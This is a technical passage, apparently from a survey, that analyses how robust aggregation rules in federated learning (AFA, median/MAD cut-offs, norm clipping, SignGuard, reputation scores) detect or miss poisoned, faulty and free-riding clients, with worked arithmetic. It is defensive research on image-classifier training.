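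In one of the original tests, 20 clients had different class mixtures from CIFAR-10. When four attackers relabelled dogs as cats, the final model misclassified 16.6% of dogs as cats, compared with 29.6% under plain averaging and 51.5% under Multi-Krum. Some of these errors were not due to the attack, since the rate was 11.8% without attackers. The method was less successful against backdoors, which make a model misclassify inputs that carry a hidden pattern. When clients had different class mixtures, it did about as well on MNIST as plain averaging does without attackers, but every defence in the comparison performed poorly on CIFAR-10.

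#### Letting old evidence fade

A running total can protect an attacker with a long good record. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (Jia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a Beta score like AFA's, but multiplies both counts by 0.95 before adding each new verdict. Older verdicts therefore count for less, and the sum of the two counts never settles above 20. However long a client has behaved well, its score falls below 0.5 after 14 consecutive bad verdicts. After 50 good rounds, AFA's trust score would need 51 consecutive bad verdicts to fall that far (own arithmetic).

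Their system has no central server. At least three other participants judge a client's update by whether it improves accuracy on public images, not by similarity, and the majority decides. This requires a suitable public dataset, which many applications lack. The client's score then serves as its weight in the average, as in AFA, but a low score never removes the client.

In a test on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the clients reversing their updates, the final model reached 72.6% accuracy. FLTrust, which needs a central server, reached 73.1%, and the best competing method without one reached 71.4%. Jia and colleagues warn against reading much into such gaps because they did not repeat the runs. The scores of honest and unreliable clients took about 50 rounds to separate, and until then the method performed about as well as plain averaging. Unreliable clients that failed 40% of the time ended with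 scores below 0.40, although the formula gives about 0.6 (own arithmetic).

Fading also helps an attacker, because the verdicts against it lose weight too. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Framework with Post-Quantum Secure Aggregation for Real-Time Threat Intelligence* (2026) describes this effect in a test where 20% of clients were attackers and began reversing their updates in round 10. The server identified them within 15 to 20 rounds, and their scores fell from 1.0 to below 0.3 by round 30. Some then sent honest updates for a while and partly recovered around rounds 40 to 50. According to the paper, its moving average, with a factor of 0.9, prevents rapid recovery. But if that factor is the weight of the old score, ten fully honest rounds would raise a score of 0.3 to about 0.76 (own arithmetic).

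#### Watching the training loss

*Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (Bhaskar, Minimol and Binu, 2026) uses a much shorter memory and doesn't compare models. Each client reports its training loss, a measure of how badly its model fits its own data. The server calculates the relative change in loss since the previous round. It flags a client if the change is unusually large, or if the loss is still high and has barely changed. A flagged client gets a reduced weight for a fixed number of rounds, and each new flag restarts the count. An honest client that triggers a false alarm therefore returns to full weight after a few normal rounds.

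With five clients on MNIST, one of them malicious, the method reached 84% accuracy after 20 rounds, compared with 41% for plain averaging. This is weak evidence, since Bhaskar and colleagues tested only one small setting and compared the method with no other defence. They describe the attack as a false report of the loss, but plain averaging ignores reported losses, so the malicious client must also have sent harmful weights to reduce its accuracy. The method depends on clients reporting their losses truthfully or lying in obvious ways, but an attacker could send a harmful model with a plausible loss.

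#### Combining several signals

*FLARE* (Younesi, Kiss and colleagues, 2025) combines three measures into one reputation score. The first is the cosine similarity between a client's update and the average of its own past updates. The second is the update's distance from that round's mean, adjusted for how much each weight normally varies. The third tracks how regularly the client takes part and how steady its response times are. The first measure may help honest clients with unusual data, because their updates can be consistent over time even if they differ from everybody else's.

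The server gives full weight to clients that score above a threshold, which adapts during training, reduced weight to those between half the threshold and the threshold, and none to those below half. Reputation rises by 0.05 after a good round and falls by 0.15 after a suspicious one. At these rates, a client that the server catches in fewer than one round in four still gains reputation overall (own arithmetic). The on-off attackers in the experiments misbehaved in 30% of rounds, slightly above that limit. It is unclear how long a penalty lasts, because the published pseudocode recalculates the score from its three parts every round, which would overwrite these changes.

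Younesi and colleagues ran 200 rounds with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of the final model depended strongly on the type of attack:

| Attack | Accuracy with FLARE (%) |
|---|---|
| Random updates | 88.6 |
| Enlarged updates | 89.4 |
| Flipped labels | 87.5 |
| On-off attack | 87.0 |
| Honest update mixed with a small, steady drift | 71.5 |
| Colluding attackers that stay within the honest spread (ALIE) | 29.3 |

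The last two figures nearly match the paper's scores for how well FLARE detected the attackers, 0.71 and 0.293, so one set may be a copying error. The training loss rose from 1.49 without an attack to 3.85 under ALIE, which supports the conclusion that FLARE failed against ALIE. Reputation offers little protection against an attacker that passes the checks in each round, because the attacker builds up a good record and keeps its full weight.

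## How bad clients in a group escape the cut-off

The three bad clients in the worked example scored 0.40 and fell just below a cut-off of 0.44. If they had scored 0.90 instead, with the seven good clients still between 0.96 and 0.99, the standard deviation would be 0.036 and the cut-off 0.897, so the server would keep all three. If only one bad client had scored 0.90 among the same seven good ones, the cut-off would be 0.92 and the server would remove it (own arithmetic).

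Statisticians call this effect masking. Rousseeuw and Hubert (2017), in *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics*, define it as outliers affecting a fitted model so strongly that the model can no longer be used to detect them. In AFA, the bad scores increase the standard deviation, which moves the cut-off away from the good scores and past the bad ones.

### The simplest case

Suppose that all good clients have the same score and that a share $f$ of the clients, less than half, scores lower by an amount $d$. The median is the good score. The mean lies $fd$ below it, so each good client is $fd$ from the mean and each bad client is $(1-f)d$ from it. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, is therefore

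$$\sigma^2 = (1-f)(fd)^2 + f\big((1-f)d\big)^2 = f(1-f)\,d^2 .$$

The server removes the group if $d > \xi\sigma$. Dividing both sides by $d$ leaves

$$f(1-f) < \frac{1}{\xi^2}.$$

The distance $d$ has dropped out, so a group that is too large for a given $\xi$ stays in however badly it scores. The limits are as follows (own arithmetic):

| $\xi$ | $1/\xi^2$ | Groups that the server can remove |
|---|---|---|
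| 2 | 0.25 | any minority |
| 2.5 | 0.16 | below 20% |
| 3 | 0.11 | below about 13% |
| 3.5 | 0.08 | below about 9% |

AFA starts each round at $\xi = 2$, the largest value at which this test can remove every minority. At that value, four bad clients out of ten would survive the first pass if the standard deviation were computed by dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$, as some software does.

Measuring from the median helps a great deal here. Chamness and Traylor (2016), in *Multiple Outliers in Small Samples*, worked out the equivalent limit for distances from the mean. They had noticed that the scores of disk drives in groups of 14 stopped abruptly at 3.474 standard deviations, and they proved that no higher score is possible in a group of that size. With $k$ outliers among $n$ values, the limit is

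$$\sqrt{\frac{(n-1)(n-k)}{nk}} .$$

For two outliers among ten values this is 1.90, so a server that removed only clients more than two standard deviations from the mean could not remove two equally bad clients out of ten. The limit rises if $n$ grows and $k$ stays the same. It hardly changes if $k$ grows in proportion to $n$, so recruiting more clients does not prevent masking in that case.

### Why later passes are weaker

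AFA raises $\xi$ after every pass that removes a client, to protect good clients, but this also protects any bad clients that are left. Suppose seven good clients score 0.97, two bad ones score 0.40 and a third bad one scores −0.80. The first cut-off is −0.11, so the server removes only the third. Two of the remaining nine clients (22%) are bad, and $\xi$ is now 2.5. With the scores held fixed, the new cut-off is 0.38, so both bad clients stay. Had $\xi$ stayed at 2, the cut-off would have been 0.50 and the server would have removed them (own arithmetic).

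The bad clients in this example need not cooperate, but an attacker who controls all three could get the same result by sacrificing one. In the simplified case, the other two survive the first pass if their scores are less than about 80% as far from the good score as the sacrificed client's. If those two have equal scores, the second pass cannot remove them (own arithmetic). The original AFA tests also had 30% bad clients, but only one kind in each run, so they did not measure whether removing one kind helps another to stay.

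### When the good scores vary

In practice, good clients' scores are never exactly equal. If they follow a bell curve, the bad group affects the cut-off by widening the spread of scores and lowering the median, which now falls among the lower-scoring good clients.

Let the good scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the bad group sit at $-d$. Half of all clients lie below the median $M$. If the whole bad group is among them, a share $(0.5-f)/(1-f)$ of the good clients is there too, and $M$ is the point on the bell curve that has this share below it. The variance of all the scores is $(1-f)(1+fd^2)$. With $\xi = 2$ the server removes the group if

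$$-d < M - 2\sqrt{(1-f)(1+fd^2)} .$$

Solving for $d$ gives the smallest distance at which the first pass works (own arithmetic):

| Share of bad clients | Median, in good standard deviations from the good mean | Distance below the good mean needed for removal |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.14 | 2.6 |
| 20% | −0.32 | 3.9 |
| 30% | −0.57 | 8.8 |
| 40% | −0.97 | 49 |

If good clients average 0.97 with a standard deviation of 0.01, bad clients that make up 30% of the total can score as low as 0.89 and escape removal, and at 40% they can score as low as 0.50. These figures assume that there are many clients and that the bad ones all have the same score. Bad clients generally hide one another less well when their scores are scattered. In simulations with 2,000 samples per case, *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) found that this masking was more of a problem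 when the outliers were densely clustered.

A large group of bad clients with scores close to the good ones can even make the server discard good clients instead. Suppose 40% of the clients are bad and score two standard deviations below the good clients' mean, where the standard deviation is that of the good scores. Measured in these standard deviations from the good mean, the overall mean is −0.80 and the median is −0.97, so the server looks for outliers among the high scores. Its cut-off is 1.53, and it discards about 6% of the good clients and none of the bad ones (own arithmetic). Rousseeuw and Hubert call it swamping when bad values make good ones look like outliers.

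A smaller multiplier counters masking but discards more good clients. Han, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Kick Bad Guys Out!*, measured how far each client model lay from the previous global model and removed those more than $\lambda$ standard deviations above the mean distance. They call this the three-sigma rule, but they use $\lambda = 0.5$ by default because it worked best of six settings between 0.5 and 3 when 40% of clients were malicious. A low setting is needed in the simplest case, where all the malicious clients lie at the same distance, because a group of 40% can then never be more than 1.22 standard deviations above the mean. However, if all clients were good and their distances followed a normal distribution, $\lambda = 0.5$ would discard about 31% of them (own arithmetic). Han and colleagues limit this loss by running the filter only after a separate similarity check has found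 something suspicious.

### A measure of spread that resists outliers

The usual remedy is to replace the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation (MAD). The server computes each score's distance from the median, takes the median of those distances and multiplies it by 1.4826, so that the result matches the standard deviation when the scores follow a bell curve. Leys, Ley and colleagues (2013), in *Detecting outliers*, recommended the MAD to psychologists because many still set their cut-offs at the mean plus or minus three standard deviations.

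Rousseeuw and Hubert illustrate the difference between the standard deviation and the MAD with five measurements of a length, all close to 6.3 except for one misrecorded as 63.1. The standard deviation is 25.4, and the wrong value lies only 1.79 standard deviations from the mean, below their usual limit of 2.5, so it would not be flagged. The MAD is 0.044, the same as without the error, and the wrong value lies more than 1,200 MADs from the median.

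In the example with three bad clients at 0.90, the MAD is 0.022. A cut-off two MADs below the median is 0.926, so the server removes all three bad clients and keeps every good one. Under the bell curve, the distance needed for removal at $\xi = 2$ falls from 2.6 to 2.4 good standard deviations for a group of 10%, from 3.9 to 3.1 for 20%, from 8.8 to 4.2 for 30%, and from 49 to 6.7 for 40% (own arithmetic). Raising $\xi$ in later passes moves the cut-off a little further out but no longer makes a large group impossible to remove.

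The breakdown value of a measure is the smallest share of the data that has to be replaced to move the result arbitrarily far. Rousseeuw and Hubert put it at about 50% for the median and the MAD, 0% for the standard deviation and 25% for the interquartile range, which is the width of the middle half of the data. *Defending the Edge* (2025), a defence against backdoors, relies on the median and the interquartile range and describes both as stable against any malicious minority, but this is true only of the median. If 30% of clients share a low score, the lower end of the interquartile range falls on that score. A cut-off two scaled interquartile ranges below the median would then lie about 1.5 times as far from the median as the group does, so the group would escape it (own arithmetic).

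The MAD also has weaknesses. It is zero if more than half of the scores are identical, so the server can't use it to scale the cut-off. *Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning* (2026) uses the standard deviation in that case, which makes masking possible again. With few clients and clean data, the MAD also varies more by chance than the standard deviation, so the cut-off may be too close to the good clients' scores.

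The operator still has to choose a multiplier, and recent methods use very different values. *TinyGuard* (2026), which compares a few summary statistics of each update, uses 2 to 3 MADs. It omits the factor 1.4826, so at 2 MADs it would flag about 9% of good clients if their scores followed a bell curve (own arithmetic). *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns* (2026) looks for clients that send made-up updates without training, and uses a multiplier of 5 for its similarity score.

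No measure of spread helps if the bad clients' scores lie among the good ones, or if most clients are bad. In the second case, the median and the MAD describe the bad clients' scores.

### What an honest majority guarantees

Muñoz-González and colleagues rely on the median score belonging to a good client, but an honest majority guarantees only that the median lies within the range of the good scores, which can be wide. Suppose four bad clients score 0.40, an honest hospital with unusual images scores 0.70, and the other five good clients score between 0.96 and 0.99. The median of the ten scores is 0.83, halfway between 0.70 and 0.96. The cut-off falls to 0.29, so the server keeps all four bad clients (own arithmetic).

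#### Unlucky rounds

Good clients must also be the majority in each round, and a server that selects clients at random can pick too few of them even when most of the population is good. Suppose 30% of a very large population of phones are bad and the server picks 50 phones per round. The number of bad phones follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 15, and the chance of 25 or more is 0.24%. Over 500 rounds, the chance that at least half the selected phones are bad in at least one round is about 70%. With 100 phones per round, that chance drops to about 1% (own arithmetic).

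If six of the ten clients in a round are attackers with matching models, the median score is theirs, so the server may keep the attackers, discard the four good clients, and record a bad verdict against each good client.

Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, derived a sample size that prevents this. Let $b/n$ be the share of bad clients in the population and $\hat b$ the number that the server's method can tolerate among the $\hat n$ clients it selects. Over $T$ rounds, the number of bad clients stays within $\hat b$ with probability at least $p$ if the server selects everybody or if

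$$\hat n \ge \frac{\ln\big(T/(1-p)\big)}{D(\hat b/\hat n,\; b/n)}, \qquad D(\alpha,\beta) = \alpha\ln\frac{\alpha}{\beta} + (1-\alpha)\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{1-\beta}.$$

The function $D$ grows as the tolerated share moves further above the actual share. For 30% bad clients, 500 rounds and 99% certainty, the formula gives about 130 clients per round (own arithmetic), somewhat more than the binomial calculation requires, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. A server that selects only one client per round avoids every bad client with probability $(1-b/n)^T$, practically zero after 500 rounds. Allouah and colleagues also found that accuracy gains diminish once the sample exceeds a certain size, so there is little reason to select far more clients than that.

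### Misjudging the number of bad clients

The sample-size formula needs an upper limit on the share of bad clients, which an operator usually has to guess. Many robust methods need a similar guess. The trimmed mean, for example, discards the $\hat b$ highest and $\hat b$ lowest values of each weight and averages the rest, where $\hat b$ is the guessed number of bad clients.

Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, showed that underestimating the number of malicious clients can make the result arbitrarily bad. For example, if three clients send enormous weights and the trimmed mean discards only the two highest values, the third still ruins the average. This problem does not apply to the coordinate-wise median, which does not use an estimate of this number.

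Guessing too high has a limited cost. Chen and colleagues measure a method's error as the squared distance between its result and the average of the good clients, relative to how much the good clients differ among themselves. With $b$ bad clients among $n$ and a guess of $\hat b \ge b$, no method can guarantee a relative error below

$$\frac{\hat b}{n-b-\hat b}.$$

With one bad client out of ten, the formula gives 0.125 for a correct guess and 0.8 for a guess of four (own arithmetic). The best method analysed comes within a factor of 84 of the limit, so the formula is a better guide to how the penalty grows than to its actual size. The penalty disappears if the good clients agree perfectly and is greatest when their data differ.

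The choice of $\xi$ implies an assumption about how many clients are bad, even though AFA does not take that number as an input. An operator who starts $\xi$ at 2.5 instead of 2 to avoid rejecting good clients is in effect assuming that no group of bad clients will make up 20% or more of the clients.

### Learning with a bad majority

If at least half of the clients are bad, comparing contributions cannot show which clients are honest. For example, if six of ten clients are attackers who train normally on relabelled images, they look just like honest clients, and the four honest ones look like outliers. An attacker may be able to reach a majority without many real devices by registering many false identities, which is called a Sybil attack.

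A server with trusted data can break the tie. *LiD-FL* (Liu, Shan and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for servers without such data. The server keeps a list of models instead of a single one. In each round, the server picks one model from the list and one client at random. The client trains the model, and the server adds the result to the list. Every client then tests all the models on its own data and votes for the best, and the server drops the model with the fewest votes.

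If a share $\gamma$ of the clients is honest, the list must hold at least $1/\gamma$ models, rounded down. With 30% honest clients, that means three models, and the new candidate makes a fourth during the vote. If the honest clients all vote for the same model, it gets at least 30% of the votes. It could come last only if the other three also got at least 30% each, which would add up to 120%. If the honest clients split their votes, dropping one model still leaves another that an honest client chose.

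The server therefore ends up with several models, some of which may be harmful, and each client has to test them and choose one. Training is also slow, because with 30% honest clients and three models, the server picks both an honest client and the best model in only one round in ten (own arithmetic). Liu and colleagues proved that the method converges when clients' data are IID and the loss function has a single minimum, but their experiments included neural networks, whose loss functions have more than one minimum. The operator must also know a lower limit for the share of honest clients, which is hard to establish if an attacker can keep registering new clients.

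## Faulty clients that send very small or very large weights

A client can escape the similarity test on its own if only the length of its update is wrong. Suppose ten clients with equal amounts of data take part in a round, each good update has norm 1, and any two good updates have a cosine of 0.36. If the server compares one client's update with the average of the other nine, the score is 0.55. The score stays the same if a fault multiplies that update by 0.001 or by 1,000, because the cosine divides each vector by its norm (own arithmetic).

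AFA's test differs from this comparison in two ways that change which faults it can find. Its average includes the client under test, so a very large contribution pulls the average towards itself. It also compares full client models, which all contain the same global model.

### Seven faults in the same round

The table uses the same ten clients, one of which is faulty. The global model has norm 10 and is at right angles to the updates. Each pair of scores lists the faulty client's score first and a typical good client's second (own arithmetic).

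| What the faulty client sends | Scores, full models | Scores, updates | Effect on the average | AFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct update × 0.001 | 0.998, 0.997 | 0.55, 0.66 | A tenth less progress | Usually keeps it |
| Correct update × 1,000 | 0.996, 0.135 | 1.00, 0.36 | Moves the model by ten times its own norm | Removes it (high) |
| Tiny random weights | 0.00, 0.997 | 0.86, 0.33 | Shrinks the model by 10% | Removes it (low) |
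| All its weights × 0.001 | 0.996, 0.997 | 0.86, 0.33 | Shrinks the model by 10% | Usually keeps it |
| The global model, unchanged | 0.998, 0.997 | undefined, 0.66 | A tenth less progress | Usually keeps it |
| Random weights with norm 10 | 0.11, 0.99 | 0.92, 0.25 | Adds noise larger than the good clients' progress | Removes it (low) |
| One weight that is not a number | undefined for all | undefined for all | Destroys the model | Keeps everybody |

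The result "Usually keeps it" depends on how much the good updates' scores vary. If the good updates differ in length by about 10%, their full-model scores have a standard deviation of about 0.0006, which is enough to hide the small differences in those rows.

The two clients with near-zero weights in the table do equal damage, but AFA catches only the one whose weights also point in a random direction. If the other client sent the same weights every round and training did not restore the lost norm, the global model would shrink to 35% of its original norm in ten rounds. Comparing updates would expose this client, because its update from the global model to near-zero weights has norm 10, ten times the normal value. That update dominates the average, so it gets a high similarity score. Muñoz-González and colleagues expect clients with very small weights to get low scores, which is correct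 for full models but not for updates.

The last row concerns "not a number" (NaN), the value a computer stores as the result of an invalid calculation such as zero divided by zero. Any sum that includes NaN is also NaN, so one such weight makes one weight of the average NaN, and then every client's score. In standard floating-point arithmetic, every less-than or greater-than comparison with NaN is false. AFA's algorithm would therefore find that the mean is not below the median, search the high scores, find none above the cut-off and stop. The new global model would contain the invalid weight, and all ten clients, including the faulty one, would be judged good. The server can prevent this with little computation by rejecting any contribution that contains a NaN or infinite value before it computes the first average.

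### Why full models all score close to 1

Write $w$ for the global model, $u$ for a client's update and $a$ for the average update. If the updates are short compared with $w$, the cosine of the full models is approximately

$$\cos(w+u,\; w+a) \approx 1 - \frac{\lVert (u-a)_\perp \rVert^2}{2\lVert w\rVert^2},$$

where $\perp$ means the part at right angles to $w$. With updates a tenth as long as the global model, as in the table, good clients lose only about 0.003 from a perfect score.

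AFA can still detect faulty clients when scores are high, because its cut-off depends on the spread of the scores and shrinks with it. The formula also shows that the cosine between full models behaves much like a squared distance, so AFA responds to the length of an update unless the extra length lies along $w$. In the table's round, an update ten times too long would score 0.79, against 0.99 for the good clients (own arithmetic).

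Rounding errors can distort the scores when the updates are very short. If the updates are a thousandth as long as the global model, good scores differ from 1 by less than a millionth. Numbers in the common 32-bit format are about 0.00000006 apart just below 1, and adding up hundreds of thousands of products introduces errors larger than this gap. A server that compares full models should compute the scores in 64-bit arithmetic.

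An unchanged model can score lower or higher than the good clients. Its distance from the average is $\lVert a\rVert$, while a good client's is $\lVert u-a\rVert$. When good updates agree closely, the unchanged model is the furthest from the average and scores low. When they mostly disagree, they nearly cancel, so the average hardly moves and the unchanged model scores higher than any good client. With the 10% variation in length assumed above, AFA would keep the unchanged model if the cosine between good updates were between roughly 0.3 and 0.6, and remove it otherwise (own arithmetic). Real clients vary more, which widens this range.

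### When one client dominates the average

Suppose nine good clients send (1, *y*), with *y* running from −0.04 to 0.04 in steps of 0.01, and a faulty client sends (0, 1000). The average is (0.9, 100), which points in almost the same direction as the faulty client's update. The faulty client scores 1.00 and the good clients score between −0.03 and 0.05. Because the mean score (0.11) is above the median (0.01), the server searches the high scores, with a cut-off of 0.61, and removes the faulty client.

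Suppose five good clients now send (1, 0.2) and four send (1, −0.2), with the same faulty client. The average is (0.9, 100.02). The five score 0.20, the four score −0.19 and the faulty client again scores 1.00. This time the mean, 0.13, is below the median, 0.20, so the server searches the low scores. The standard deviation is 0.34, which puts the cut-off at −0.48. No client scores that low, so the loop ends and (0.9, 100.02) goes into the new global model (own arithmetic).

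The server misses the faulty client only because it checks for outliers on the low side of the scores instead of the high side. The cut-off on the high side would have been 0.89, and a server that checked both sides in every pass would have removed the client. With one dominating client among $n$ and a median score of $m$, AFA checks the low side if the good clients' mean score is more than $(1-m)/(n-1)$ below the median. When the median is near 0, this gap is about 0.11 for ten clients but only 0.01 for a hundred, so a lone faulty client is easier to miss in a larger group (own arithmetic).

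Such a gap is unlikely if the fault is random. The cosine of two independent random vectors with $d$ entries has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$, because the products in the dot product have random signs and largely cancel, while the norms grow with $d$. For the MNIST network in the AFA tests, which has 536,000 weights, the standard deviation is about 0.001. Good clients' scores against a huge random vector will therefore be almost identical, as in the case that AFA handles correctly. The other case needs a fault in a direction on which good clients already disagree, such as when one client trains with far too large a step size and the clients fall into two groups with different data.

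AFA can also miss an oversized update whose score is neither too low nor too high. As an update grows, its full-model score first drops below the good scores and later rises above them, so at some length it matches them. In the table's round this happens at about 89 times the correct length, where every client scores 0.76. AFA then has nothing to detect, although the average moves the global model by more than 90% of its own norm. If the good scores had a standard deviation of 0.01, AFA would miss updates roughly 85 to 94 times too long (own arithmetic). An accidental fault would rarely fall in so narrow a range, but an attacker could aim for it.

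### Late in training

Methods that compare updates also become less reliable as the model converges. Che, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure-CHG*, argue that the average update then approaches zero, so small disturbances can turn it in any direction. They conclude that about half of the honest clients will have a negative cosine with the average. Their filter discards clients with negative scores, so it runs only early in training, until the loss stops improving quickly.

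The figure of one half holds only if honest updates late in training are pure noise with a mean of zero and the average leaves out the client being tested. If the average includes that client, its own update raises its cosine with the average. With $K$ independent noise vectors in a high dimension, each has a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{K}$ with their average, or 0.32 for ten clients, and almost none of the cosines are negative (own arithmetic). The main conclusion still holds, because a client that sends noise of normal length also scores 0.32.

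A smaller faulty update can also dominate the average at this stage. If the good updates are unrelated, a faulty client that sends noise three times as long as a good update scores 0.71, while the good clients score 0.24. With the agreement assumed in the table, the same faulty client would score 0.45 and the good clients 0.59 (own arithmetic).

Che and colleagues argue that Euclidean distance also fails late in training, because good and bad updates both become tiny. But they assume an attacker who deliberately keeps its updates as short as everyone else's, which a malfunctioning device doesn't do. If the device's errors stay the same size while honest updates shrink, its faulty updates become easier to detect by length.

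Zhang and colleagues found that crude random noise is an effective attack. Clients that sent random numbers reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 71.2% to 50.3%, averaged over the defences in their benchmark. This was the lowest accuracy under any of the eight model-poisoning attacks they tested. They suggest that the attack is harder to recognise late in training because the distribution of honest updates starts to resemble random noise.

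### Limiting the length of an update

The most direct repair is norm clipping. The server sets a maximum norm $M$ and shortens every longer update to that length before averaging:

$$\tilde u^k = \frac{u^k}{\max\left(1,\; \lVert u^k\rVert / M\right)} .$$

With $M = 1$, clipping exactly restores the correct update for the client that multiplied its update by 1,000. If the error also affects the direction, clipping limits the shift from each faulty client to $M/n$ per round. Clipping also helps the similarity test. In the example where AFA searched the wrong side, clipping to the median norm of 1.02 would turn (0, 1000) into (0, 1.02). The faulty client would then score 0.13, far below a cut-off of 0.47, and the server would remove it (own arithmetic).

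Clipping must apply to updates, because shortening full models would distort the global model they contain. It does not correct contributions that are too small. A fixed limit $M$ also becomes too high as training proceeds. If good updates shrink to a tenth of $M$, a clipped faulty update can still be ten times as long as a good one.

In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, norm clipping raised average accuracy under model-poisoning attacks from 62.4% to 77.9% on MNIST and from 57.2% to 65.4% on CIFAR-10, compared with plain averaging. These averages include attacks that keep to a normal length, so they probably understate its value against oversized updates. Centred clipping, a variant in the same benchmark, limits each update's distance from the previous round's average $v$ instead of its length:

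$$v_{\text{new}} = v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_k (u^k - v)\,\min\left(1,\; \frac{\tau}{\lVert u^k - v\rVert}\right).$$

It did worse, at 66.8% and 61.9%. FLTrust and FLAME, another defence, also control the length of updates, but they choose their reference differently.

#### Lower and upper bounds

A server can also reject updates of the wrong length altogether. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Collaborative Malicious Gradient Filtering*, proposed SignGuard, which computes the median norm $M$ of each round's updates and keeps an update only if

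$$L \le \frac{\lVert u^k\rVert}{M} \le R, \qquad L = 0.1,\; R = 3 .$$

The lower bound is loose because short updates do little harm. SignGuard then clips the remaining updates to the median norm. The median shrinks along with the good clients' norms, so the limits don't become outdated as fixed limits would.

The bounds catch every finite fault in the table. The ratios are 0.001 and 1,000 for the two scaled updates, 0 for the unchanged model, 10 for both kinds of near-zero weights and 14 for the random weights (own arithmetic). An invalid value also fails the test, because SignGuard accepts only updates whose ratio is within the bounds. This works only if the server excludes the invalid value when it computes the median.

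An update's length does not indicate its direction, so SignGuard adds a second filter. For a random 10% of the weights, it counts how many entries of each update are positive, negative or zero, then keeps the largest group of clients with similar proportions. Xu and colleagues tested SignGuard with 50 clients, ten of them bad. When the bad clients sent random values, plain averaging reached 44.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and SignGuard reached 92.8%, close to the 93.2% that plain averaging reached without an attack. Multi-Krum reached 92.9%, so this kind of fault does not require a specialised filter.

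Reversed updates were harder to detect, because reversing an update doesn't change its length and barely changed the proportions of positive and negative entries, which were about equally common in this network. SignGuard kept 39% of the reversed updates and only 69% of the honest ones. A version that also used cosine similarity kept 10% of the reversed updates, but under four other attacks it kept about 78% of honest updates, compared with about 96% for the version without cosine. Adding a similarity test therefore considerably increased false positives, even with data divided evenly among the clients.

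The bounds can also reject honest clients because they have an unusual amount of data. In federated averaging, if all clients make the same number of passes over their data, a client with 30 times as much data as the others takes 30 times as many training steps, so its update may well be more than three times the median length. Xu and colleagues avoided this problem in their tests by having every client take a single step per round.

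Zuo, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *H+*, use a gradual penalty instead of fixed bounds. They subtract a multiple of

$$\max\left(\text{norm},\; \frac{\tau}{\text{norm}}\right)$$

from each client's similarity score, where $\tau$ is a setting. The penalty is smallest at a norm of $\sqrt{\tau}$ and ten times as large for updates ten times too long or ten times too short. Unlike SignGuard's bounds, it doesn't follow the good clients' norms. Once these fall well below $\sqrt{\tau}$, a faulty update of the old length gets a smaller penalty than the honest ones.

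Zuo and colleagues also replace the cosine, partly because, they say, it tends to zero in high dimensions. That is true of unrelated vectors, but good updates that share a direction can keep a substantial cosine with any number of weights. Their replacement compares a reference $x$ with an update $y$ entry by entry, averaging $|x_i| / (|y_i - x_i| + |x_i|)$ over randomly chosen entries. Unlike the cosine, it responds to length. An update with the reference's direction scores 0.001 if it is 1,000 times too long, but still 0.5 if it is almost zero (own arithmetic), so the measure penalizes very long updates much more than very short ones.

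#### Euclidean distance

With Euclidean distance, AFA's score becomes

$$s_k = \lVert w^k - \bar w\rVert,$$

where $\bar w$ is the average of the client models. One enormous client among ten drags the average a tenth of the way towards itself. It is then nine times as far from the average as the good clients are. In the example where AFA searched the wrong side, the faulty client's distance is 900 and the good clients' distances are about 100. The mean is above the median, the cut-off is about 580, and the server removes the faulty client (own arithmetic). The blind spot disappears as well, because a lone oversized update is always further from the average than the good ones.

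Like full-model cosine, distance has trouble detecting contributions that are too small. In the table's round, the unchanged model is closer to the average (0.59) than a good client is (0.76). A lower bound on the update's norm is a simpler and more reliable test for these contributions.

### Clients that return no real work

A client that sends back the global model may have crashed before training, or may be avoiding the work on purpose. *Free-riders in Federated Learning* (2019) defines a free-rider as a client that fakes its update instead of training on local data. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), a survey, lists lack of data, privacy concerns and too little computing power as reasons for free-riding. The free-rider still receives the finished model, which may be valuable if the other participants have rare data.

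Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi (2020), in *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning*, analysed the effect on training. If free-riders declare a share $\varphi$ of all the data and return $w_t$ unchanged, the new global model is

$$w_{t+1} = (1-\varphi)\,\bar w_{\text{good}} + \varphi\, w_t,$$

where $\bar w_{\text{good}}$ is the good clients' average. The model moves in the right direction but covers only a fraction $1-\varphi$ of the distance. Under simplifying assumptions about the loss, Fraboni and colleagues proved that training still converges on average to the model that the good clients would have produced alone. The server doesn't check how much data a client has, so a free-rider can increase its share simply by declaring more.

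They tested this with five honest clients and one, five or 45 free-riders. On a task of predicting the next character in Shakespeare's plays, the final accuracy stayed within the normal variation between training runs in all three cases. With half the declared data belonging to free-riders, the loss fell slightly more slowly. With 90%, it fell too slowly to reach its minimum in a reasonable number of rounds. The survey warns that returning the global model can reduce accuracy, which is consistent with these results if training stops after a fixed number of rounds.

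The server can easily detect an unchanged model by subtracting the global model from what the client returned and checking whether the result is zero. It could then leave the client out of the average without recording a bad verdict, since a crash is not evidence of malice.

A free-rider can defeat this check by adding random noise. Fraboni and colleagues' free-riders estimated the noise level from the change in the global model during the first round and reduced it over time. In the round shown in the table, such a client's update would be about 0.65 times as long as a good one and would pass SignGuard's bounds on length. Its full-model score would be 0.9966, against 0.9971 for the good clients, so AFA would probably keep it. Comparing updates would work much better, since the noise has a cosine of only 0.11 with the average update, while good updates have 0.65 (own arithmetic).

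The survey describes a more convincing free-rider, which subtracts one earlier global model from the next and returns the difference as its update. This update has a plausible length and the direction of the previous round's progress, so its similarity to the average may make the client look honest. Fraboni and colleagues argue that outlier detection is unsuitable against free-riders in general, because free-riders deliberately avoid disturbing training.

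### Simulated faults and real ones

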